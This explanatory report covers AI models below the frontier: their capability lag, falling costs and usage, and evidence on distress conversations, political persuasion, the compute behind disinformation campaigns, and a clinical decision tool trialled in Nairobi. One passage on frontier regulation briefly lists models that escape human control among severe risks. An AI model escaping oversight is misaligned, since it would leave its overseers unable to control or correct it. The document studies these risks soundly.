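# Deploying AI models below the frontier: their effects on people and how developers balance benefit and risk

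## What models below the frontier are and who uses them

Language models are programs that write text and code, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Companies release new ones almost daily, but only a handful at any one time are frontier models, the most capable in existence. A sub-frontier model is clearly less capable than the best available when someone uses it. People who study the risks of AI focus less on sub-frontier models, yet these models process most of the text that passes through at least two large platforms for software developers.

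The frontier moves, so a model can fall below it without changing. The research group Epoch AI tracks the frontier by combining results from many benchmarks (standardised tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Since September 2024 the top score has risen by about 14 points a year.

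Whether a model is below the frontier depends on the date. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model that OpenAI released in March 2026, is far below the 2026 frontier. Epoch AI scored it at 146 and GPT-5.5, released in April, at 158. But GPT-5.4 Nano is slightly above the frontier of December 2024, when the best model was OpenAI's o1, at about 143. The uncertainty ranges of those two scores just overlap. GPT-5.4 Nano's lead over GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship in November 2024, is much more certain, as GPT-4o scored 129.

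This affects how to read evidence, because trials often take a year or more to be published, and a paper from 2026 may well describe a model from 2024. The label "flagship" doesn't reliably identify a frontier model either, since o1-mini had already scored 137 two months before that version of GPT-4o came out. The right comparison for a model in a trial or an incident is the best model that existed on the day it was used. In practice, that means the best released model, because outsiders can rarely score unreleased ones. For example, Epoch AI's table from May 2026 lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased and gives no score for it.

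### What a deployment consists of

A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes them, which lets anyone download, run and alter it. Otherwise, people can only use it as a hosted model, which runs on the computers of the developer or another provider and which they reach through an app or a programming interface (API). Open-weight models are often hosted too, since any company with suitable hardware can run them.

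*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, describes what openness allows and prevents. A business can run an open-weight model privately without sending data back to the developer, adapt it to its own task, and rely on nobody changing or withdrawing it. For the same reasons, the developer permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban a user or recall the model.

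Three further terms describe what people do to a model, or put around it:

- Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on selected data to change what it does. It alters the weights themselves, so it takes either a copy of them or a provider who offers the service.
- A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the deployer gives the model before the user writes anything. It leaves the weights alone, and the deployer can rewrite it in minutes.
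- A classifier is a separate program, often a small model, that labels requests or replies as allowed or not. It works only where somebody controls the traffic, and a person running a downloaded model can simply leave it out.

### Four kinds of model below the frontier

Most large developers sell smaller models alongside their best ones. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October 2026 for high-volume work that needs quick answers, such as sorting messages, extracting facts from documents and routing requests. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Haiku 5.5*, lists prices per million tokens (a token is a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word). For prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. Claude Opus 5.5 costs forty times as much, and Claude Fable 5.1, the most expensive model in the comparison, costs a hundred times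 as much. Haiku's prices are five times as high for longer prompts. Haiku 5.5 also has its own safety evaluations.

Developers can make a smaller model from a larger one by training it to imitate the larger model's outputs (distillation), storing the larger model's weights at lower precision (quantization) or removing the weights that contribute least (pruning). The resulting models keep much of the larger model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost, a point Maldonado makes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* when criticising laws that define frontier models by the computation used to train them.

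Older models that stay in service form another group. Anthropic has committed not to retire Haiku 5.5 before 7 October 2027. If the frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year, the unchanged model will fall behind by more points in that time than separate GPT-5.4 Nano from GPT-5.5. Developers eventually retire hosted models, but people can keep running copies of an open-weight model for as long as they want.

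Open-weight models, including those from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, have also been below the frontier so far. The strongest have trailed the strongest closed models by some months. Publishing weights doesn't make a model weaker, though, and a developer could publish a frontier model at any time.

Specialised models do one job. Some are general models that someone has fine-tuned, and others were built for the task. For instance, the technology company Cisco has released Antares, a set of open-weight models that look for vulnerabilities in code, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A specialised model could score badly on a general index and still be very good at its one task, so it has to be compared with other models on that task.

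The groups overlap a good deal. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B is small and open-weight, and it is now old too, since it dates from August 2025. A clinic that fine-tuned it to summarise referral letters would make it specialised as well.

### How far behind they are

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the most capable open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 152. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153 five months earlier, and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 158.

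The four-month lag is a rough estimate. At the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would correspond to nearly seven months. The scores are also uncertain, and the ranges for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 overlap. Later findings collected in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* suggest that the lag also depends on the ability being tested.

| Published | Ability compared | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
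|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | Overall | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Cyber attack skills | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning (furniture assembly) | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cyber attack skills | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short exercises, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated company networks, where a model has to sustain a long attack without help, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so by its account the gap had narrowed. But it warned that two closed models,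 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large jumps in April 2026, and that its results did not show whether open-weight models would match them. Epoch AI's longer figure in October is for a newer model, GLM-5.3, on a different set of tests, so the two figures do not establish a trend. Four to seven months seems a safer estimate of the gap than four alone.

These figures are for the largest open-weight models, which need more hardware than most people own. The main estimate for ordinary machines is from August 2025, when Epoch AI found that a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. One of these models, a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 released in July 2025, scored 53 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 52 for o1 from December 2024. On GPQA Diamond,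 a multiple-choice exam in doctoral-level science, it scored 71% and o1 scored 75%. Epoch AI cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Its page on open-weight models lists no newer estimate for consumer hardware.

### What the same ability costs over time

The cost of a given level of ability also falls quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games falls 13-fold a year. Early in 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did the same for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop.

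The cost of an ability falls fastest when the ability is new. When models first reach a given score, the cost of reaching it falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, and two years later the rate is 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If that is right, the steepest price cuts come just behind the frontier, where many of the models described here sit.

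*The Price of Progress* (2025), a study by MIT researchers, gives a lower estimate of roughly 5 to 10-fold a year. It cites earlier work with results from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Roodman and Bye themselves call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Nils Lehr, a reader, objected under their post that AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the fall in price may be subsidy. A hospital that has a nurse read every automated summary also has to pay for the nurse's time, which doesn't get cheaper at the same rate. The fall in price itself is not in dispute, however, and even at the lower estimated rates, the best AI ability of a year ago becomes affordable for jobs where it was then too expensive.

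### Who uses them

The most detailed public figures on use come from companies that pass developers' requests on to many different models. On OpenRouter, one of the largest, open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31% in the week of 1 December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026, according to the company's *State of AI 2026* (2026). *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of 100 trillion tokens on the same platform, similarly put the share at about a third in late 2025.

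Vercel, a web-hosting company with a similar service, has seen a similar shift. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open-weight models accounted for 56% of its tokens in August 2026, and the German technology outlet heise online (2026) reports that the share had passed 70% by October. The share is much lower among business customers of the data company Databricks, but it rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November, according to *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026). People who sign up with OpenRouter or Vercel have chosen a service that makes it easy to shop around for a cheap model, so their usage probably overstates the share elsewhere.

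Sub-frontier models include closed developers' small models as well as open-weight models. In OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for the thirty days to early December 2026, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranks first with 326 trillion tokens, about ten times as many as Claude Opus 5.5 in sixth. Five of the top ten models have "Flash" in their names, a common label for a developer's smaller, faster model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, from the same inexpensive line as GPT-5.6 Luna, is fifth. Neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra is in the top ten.

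Spending, by contrast, still goes mostly to closed models. They account for nearly three-quarters of it on OpenRouter, and open-weight models accounted for only 14% of spending on Vercel in August. Customers apparently keep paying for stronger models where they think the difference is worth the price.

Token totals also don't show how many people use a model. By November, 79% of OpenRouter's tokens but only 21% of its requests came from accounts that behave like agents, meaning programs that call a model repeatedly to finish one task. An agent sends its instructions, files and earlier results back to the model at each step, so in October its average request ran to 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for a request from an account that behaves like a person. In early January, agent accounts paid more per million tokens than person-like accounts ($1.00 against $0.82), but by the week of 9 November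 they paid much less ($0.12 against $0.41). Much of the growth in the use of cheap models therefore comes from programs calling them, often with no person reading each reply.

Older models seem to get little use on these platforms. In *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, Cawley (2026) reported that Vercel put the half-life of a model at six weeks in November 2026, with most traffic going to models less than two months old. Developers on these platforms can often switch models by changing one line of code, but a hospital that has tested and approved a particular version cannot switch as easily and may keep it for years.

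These figures cover only traffic through commercial platforms. They leave out models running on users' own machines and people who use free chat apps. Download counts would only partly show how much the models on users' machines are used, since one download may go unused while another serves thousands of people a day.

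## Estimating how much a less capable model can matter

How much good or harm a model does depends on more than its ability. A rough estimate multiplies four quantities and subtracts what would have happened anyway:

Net effect = (people reached × uses per person × chance of an effect per use × size of the effect) − what would have happened without the model

If a tutoring app has 100,000 pupils who each ask it 50 questions a term, and one answer in 20 clears up a misunderstanding, the app clears up 250,000 misunderstandings a term. If teachers, textbooks or another chatbot would have cleared up 200,000 of those anyway, the app is responsible for the other 50,000. Harms can be estimated the same way, by counting damaging answers instead of helpful ones.

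A model's capability mainly affects how likely it is to have an effect and how large that effect is. A better model makes fewer mistakes and can do some things a weaker one can't. How many people a model reaches and how often they use it depend more on price, speed and whether it is built into a product people already have. Small and open-weight models do well on price and speed, which helps to explain why they process so many tokens. But capability also affects reach, since people tend to seek out better models, and a developer can make bad replies rarer by training a model to behave differently, without making it more capable.

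The term after the minus sign depends on what alternatives people have. A new model changes little, however many users it has, if they would otherwise have used one just like it, but even a mediocre model can change a lot for people who would otherwise have had no help. When the effect is a harm, the difference is called the marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what is possible without it.

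Tasks also differ in how much ability they need. Almost any recent model can write a convincing message, and extra ability may add little once the text is fluent and plausible. A million adequate messages may change some minds. Finding an unknown flaw in well-defended software, or working out why a difficult laboratory procedure keeps failing, takes skill that few people have. A model without that skill has almost no chance of success, and many failed attempts at the laboratory procedure achieve no more than one.

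### A worked example: users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The post gives only percentages, but ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. That makes about 1.2 million people a week. If 1% of them got a bad reply, that would be 12,000 people a week.

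The 1% is an assumption, because OpenAI did not publish the real rate. In OpenAI's tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. The remaining 9% is not a good substitute for the 1%, because OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to draw out bad replies and warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Experts also disagree about which replies are bad. Clinicians who rated the same replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

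Most of these users probably talked to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, which was released in August 2025 and was at or near the frontier. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI had also begun in September to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to GPT-5-thinking, a version that reasons at length before it replies. Some users were still on other models, and OpenAI did not break its figures down by model. The example therefore shows how much reach matters but provides little evidence about sub-frontier models in particular.

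GPT-4o is a useful comparison because it was well below the frontier by October 2025. Clinicians who rated replies to difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Greater ability may not explain all of this difference, because OpenAI also estimated that undesired replies on this subject had fallen by 65% in use since August, after it retrained GPT-5 and added other safeguards. If the rate was 1% after those changes, it was about 2.9% before them, or 34,000 people a week. So the chance of an undesired reply may have changed almost threefold within a single model generation.

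A smaller service can have a much worse model and still do less harm in total. A companion app with a million weekly users, the same share of them in distress, and a model that replies badly 10% of the time would give a bad reply to 150 people a week. But the app would be much worse for anyone who relies on it, and a hundred such apps would together give bad replies to 15,000 people a week, more than the 12,000 in the ChatGPT example.

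The 0.15% is the share of users who bring suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT. It doesn't measure harm that ChatGPT caused, because people would have had these thoughts without it. A bad reply may have no effect, and some of the 1,188,000 people who got an acceptable reply may have called a helpline because of it. The net effect depends on what these people would have done without ChatGPT. Some would have talked to a friend or searched the web, and others would have told nobody. OpenAI's figures don't cover this, so it is uncertain whether the net effect is good or bad.

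The rate could also be an overestimate. Any system that looks for rare cases among hundreds of millions of people flags some people by mistake, and OpenAI says it has to accept some of these errors to catch enough of the real cases. If its system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those mistakes would make up a third of the 0.15%. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 wouldn't give a reliable yearly total either, because many of the same people may be counted in more than one week.

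### How much persuasion depends on ability

Researchers have measured political persuasion in more detail than most other effects, and the results suggest that a model's ability matters less than one might expect. The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

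The models ranged from a version of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 beta, then among the most advanced. When the researchers gave open-weight models of different sizes the same conversational training, each tenfold increase in the computation behind a model added 1.8 points. The researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasion among models that companies had trained in their own ways. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points, which the researchers estimated was more than a model would gain from a hundredfold increase in computation.

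Prompting also mattered. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence produced an average shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for telling it simply to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point.

The researchers then tried two ways of training models to persuade. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference. For the other method, they trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This method raised the effect of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a good laptop, from about 6 points to about 9.

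| Model | Estimated training computation (Llama-3.1-8B = 1) | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | About 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with the judge | 1 (without the judge) | About 9 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | About 50 | 8.6 |
| Grok-3 beta | About 620 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 280 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | About 50 | 11.8 |

With the judge, the small model did at least as well as one that had taken about 50 times as much computation to train. But that larger model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, was no longer at the frontier when the experiments took place, and the small model was still about 3 points behind the March 2025 version. The small model also relied on a large one, because the judge was itself GPT-4o. Hackenburg says in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that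 very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". This is slightly imprecise, because the gain did not come from fine-tuning on persuasive conversations. Someone who wanted the same result using only a laptop would need a smaller judge and tens of thousands of conversations to train it on.

Even without the judge, the small model had about 70% of the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. That may well be enough for somebody who wants to influence many people cheaply.

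The more persuasive setups also tended to be less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Larger models were not always more accurate, either. GPT-4.5, one of the largest models in the study, got more than 30% of its claims wrong in one experiment, about as many as the smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

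A later study, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), is better evidence that ability matters. It compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements in August 2025. The four chatbots raised support for making illegal immigrants eligible for lower in-state college fees by an average of 20 percentage points, while the advertisement raised it by 13.5. Earlier Claude models had only matched such advertisements, so newer models seem to persuade better. But the ranking within the experiment did not follow general ability. Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash did at least as well as Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before as its flagship, though the gap between them is small enough to be chance.

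*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. It lists two models with 32 billion parameters among the best persuaders in a simulated campaign, but the voters were also simulated, by OpenAI's o4-mini.

These experiments all measure what happens once someone is in a conversation, but campaigns first have to get people's attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) included that step in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They estimated that persuading one voter with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, compared with $100 using ordinary campaign methods. The chatbot wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation, which cost a few cents at most, so nearly all the money would go on finding voters and getting them to talk. They concluded that campaigns could still expand their ordinary methods much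 more easily than chatbot persuasion. Using a cheaper model would barely change the cost per persuaded voter, and a more persuasive model would matter only for people who agree to chat.

Persuasive effects also fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models beat champion debaters by 4.6 points, but five to ten months later the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The models also lost their whole advantage over the debaters when they had to match people's message length and writing speed. That suggests they won by supplying more claims in the time available, and small models can also write quickly. The same researchers point out that pieces of digital content differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so reach can matter more than persuasiveness.

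### What a harmful campaign needs in computing power

If fairly small models are good enough for some harmful tasks, it matters how many people could afford to run them. In *Small models, big threats*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Puri (2026) tried to estimate this number for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

Puri began with results for more than 5,000 open-weight models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, science and following instructions. For each date, he took the models that beat a given average and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For an average of 35%, a middling score on a leaderboard where the best model averaged 52%, that size shrank about tenfold in a year. The paper is from January 2026, but Puri last consulted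 its online sources in May 2025, so the year probably ended around then.

He then estimated the computing power behind four kinds of campaign, using real cases to set their scale:

- Fraudulent emails to about 1,000 employees, modelled on a 2015 fraud that cost the networking company Ubiquiti more than $46 million.
- About 65,000 divisive tweets in two weeks, modelled on a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about Brexit.
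- About 100,000 fake nude images, modelled on the spread of the DeepNude app in 2019.
- Phone fraud with a cloned voice that answers the victim within a second or two.

Puri split each campaign into pieces of text, images or audio and measured how much computing each piece required on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip. He repeated the calculation many times with different model sizes, message lengths and timescales. He then widened the resulting ranges tenfold at both ends to allow for steps he had missed and for more efficient methods. Even so, a single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, a chip in high-end desktop computers, could handle most of each range. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would exceed the highest estimate for every campaign.

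A rough calculation for the Brexit case shows why the needs are so modest. Puri allows for up to 100,000 posts of up to 100 tokens each, or at most ten million tokens in total. Over 15 days, that is fewer than eight tokens a second. At Claude Haiku 5.5's price of 50 cents per million tokens, generating all the text would cost at most $5.

Legitimate work often needs more computing power than campaigns that spread fake content. By Puri's figures, the computation that one academic project used to predict the shapes of 559 proteins could produce hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content. A limit on computing power tight enough to stop these campaigns would therefore also stop a lot of ordinary research.

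The paper has important limits, several of which Puri states himself. High benchmark scores don't guarantee that a model is useful. He writes that nobody has fully shown that models under 30 billion parameters can carry out these campaigns well enough, though he expects they will soon be able to if they can't already. Investigators rarely disclose which models real attackers used. His email case also assumes the attacker already controls the company's email accounts, and gaining that control is surely the harder part.

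Puri's results show how many attempts people can afford, but they give little evidence of how likely an attempt is to work or how much damage it does. The Brexit accounts posted 65,000 tweets, but we can't tell from that number how many votes they changed, and the persuasion experiments suggest that a short message is less persuasive than a conversation. The paper does show that the cost of running a model no longer limits these campaigns.

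### The case for attending chiefly to the frontier

The opposing view is that the gravest harms require abilities that only the most capable models have. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed special rules for models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples include models that let a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon, models that carry out cyberattacks of unprecedented power and models that escape human control. The paper argued for acting early because dangerous abilities can appear without warning as developers build more capable models, and because developers can't reliably prevent misuse once a model is in use. It added that abilities spread quickly, since developers publish their models, rivals reproduce them and some may be stolen.

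This argument relies on two terms of the estimate, the size of the effect and the subtraction of what would happen without the model. Size matters because even very unlikely disasters can outweigh common, smaller harms. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a disaster that kills a million people amounts to an expected 1,000 deaths a year. The subtraction matters because Anderljung and colleagues would call an ability dangerous only if access to it makes harm significantly more likely. By that test, a model behind the frontier seems to add very little risk, since a better one already exists.

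But the right comparison is with the best alternative that a would-be attacker can actually use. A frontier model whose developer refuses dangerous requests and bans the people who make them may be less useful to an attacker than a weaker model without those safeguards. This is one reason the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. Users can also fine-tune an open-weight model, so people may end up running a more dangerous version than the one its developer tested.

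Comparing each release only with what came before can also hide a gradual rise in risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large increase in overall risk. Ten releases in a row could each look harmless next to the previous one and together take the world from a safe level of ability to an unsafe one.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, partly because they often describe the same ability at different dates. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains this by treating an AI model's performance as p = f(i), where i is the developer's spending on training compute. Over time, better chips and methods raise performance at every level of spending. A given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. A given budget also buys better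 performance, so the biggest spenders stay ahead and usually discover dangerous abilities first. Watching the biggest developers therefore covers the worst risks only for the short time until others catch up, since open-weight models are four to seven months behind.

In some areas the gap may be smaller still. When OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). But building a working weapon takes much more than the knowledge this test measures.

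Being behind the frontier does matter when attackers and defenders compete directly. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leading developers could use their better models to find and fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. They are less hopeful about biology, where attack may be much easier than defence. A model that can help make a dangerous pathogen remains just as dangerous after a better model appears, unless the better model has helped produce a defence.

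There is hardly any disagreement about everyday harms. Anderljung and colleagues say that the risks of existing systems need urgent attention too, and that rules for frontier models should be only one part of a wider policy. Their list of dangerous frontier abilities includes highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each individual. Later experiments suggest that this example does not belong on that list, because tailoring adds little and small models persuade fairly well.

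A conflict remains over where to put limited money and attention. The answer depends on the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Nobody can measure that chance the way OpenAI can count users in distress. People will probably favour the frontier if they put the chance at one in a thousand a year, but probably not if they put it at one in a million.

The effect of a dangerous model also depends on how many people can get it. Anderljung and colleagues assumed that highly capable models would stay expensive to create. They wrote that if millions of people could create such models, regulating how people use them and protecting against dangerous uses might make more sense. Training a leading model is still far too expensive for most people, but they can use a model without training it if it is available to download.

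## Testing whether the model helps: health, teaching and farming

Someone who deploys a model to help people needs to know what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so researchers compare groups. In a randomised controlled trial, they randomly choose who gets the model. With enough people, the groups should be alike in most other ways, so a large difference in results is probably due to the model.

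### Designing a fair test

Researchers first have to choose what the comparison group gets. If it gets no help, the trial can show whether the model does any good at all, but the model might still do worse than a leaflet. A clinic deciding whether to adopt the model needs to compare it with the service it already offers, and a clinic deciding whether to pay for a better model needs to compare the two models.

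Satisfaction is easy to measure but can be a poor guide to benefit. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) found that at clinics in Nairobi, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines went on to seek care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received an inappropriate one. They suggest that patients judged their care partly by whether they felt they got the medicine they needed. It is better to measure health, learning or income directly, and to publish the main measure in advance so that nobody can pick the most flattering result afterwards.

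The trial also has to last long enough to test whether the benefit persists, because a pupil who does well with a tutor at hand may remember little a month later. The cost per person should include training, software and staff time as well as the price of the model.

### Fewer errors at clinics in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends a clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o as the clinician finishes each part and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert before they continue, but they can ignore the advice. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. The clinical officer received a yellow alert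 with advice to check his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect.

GPT-4o was below the frontier throughout, about a year's progress behind OpenAI's o1. Penda chose it partly for its speed. In early tests, advice often arrived after the clinician had explained the plan to the patient, and clinicians found it awkward to go back on what they had said.

Two studies in 2025 tested the tool. In both, about half the clinicians were randomly assigned the tool, and the others used the same record system without it. The later study is Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in *Nature Medicine*.

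| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | January to April 2025 | April to July 2025 |
| Sample | 39,849 visits, 106 clinicians | 9,691 patients, 103 clinicians |
| Main measure | Errors that doctors found in visit notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | No significant difference |
| Funder | OpenAI, which also took part in the analysis | Gates Foundation |

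To measure errors, 108 doctors rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Their ratings imply one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits where the clinician had it. Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit agreed only moderately more often than chance, but their disagreement should affect both groups alike.

Fewer errors in the notes don't prove that patients were healthier. The doctors saw only what clinicians had written down, and the tool prompted clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, a typical note had about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who asked the same questions but recorded more of the answers would seem to have made fewer errors. Many real errors also do no lasting harm, because most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those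 in the AI group and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda had no answer from about 60% of patients.

Korom and colleagues report this result openly in the body of the paper, but their abstract mentions only the fall in errors and the clinicians' favourable opinions. OpenAI's part in the study is a reason to read past the abstract. OpenAI also chose the doctors who rated the notes. When two of its own models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rated the visits instead, their ratings showed a larger fall in treatment errors (22% and 19%), possibly because models give higher ratings to notes that another model has helped to shape.

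### Did patients do better?

Agweyu and colleagues measured patient outcomes, counting a treatment as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family doctors judged the cases. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

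Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment can reverse the direction of the result because some clinics made up a larger share of one group than of the other. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group and only 9% of the other. If treatment failed more often at that clinic for reasons unrelated to the tool, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it was.

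Slightly more treatments failed in the AI group. Michigan Public, however, reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant, which readers could easily take to mean that fewer failed. The University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, reported the improvement in decisions in its headline and the lack of a significant effect on patients in the line below.

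The trial makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. The researchers had planned for a trial large enough to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which would have been a very large effect. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

The study also offers some clues about why better notes may not have led to much better health. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated 92% safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 of the 1,000 cases and ignored it in 232. Their notes were more likely to include an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan, but the researchers found no clear change in how clinicians prescribed antibiotics for fever or managed high blood pressure. Some of these groups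 were small, so the researchers could have missed modest changes.

How Penda introduced the tool also seems to matter. In the first month of the earlier study, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be chance. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. Errors fell by 13% in the following weeks, with the same model. Agweyu and colleagues added no such incentives, which may be another reason for the small effect.

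### What it would cost to prevent one failure

The randomised trial allows a rough estimate of cost per benefit. GPT-4o cost an average of $0.04 per patient, or $40 per 1,000 patients. The best estimate is that the tool prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, so each prevented failure would cost $8 in model fees. The range runs from 13 fewer failures, at about $3 each, to one extra failure, in which case Penda would spend the $40 for a slightly worse result. The $8 figure is very uncertain because the trial could not distinguish the tool's effect on failures from zero.

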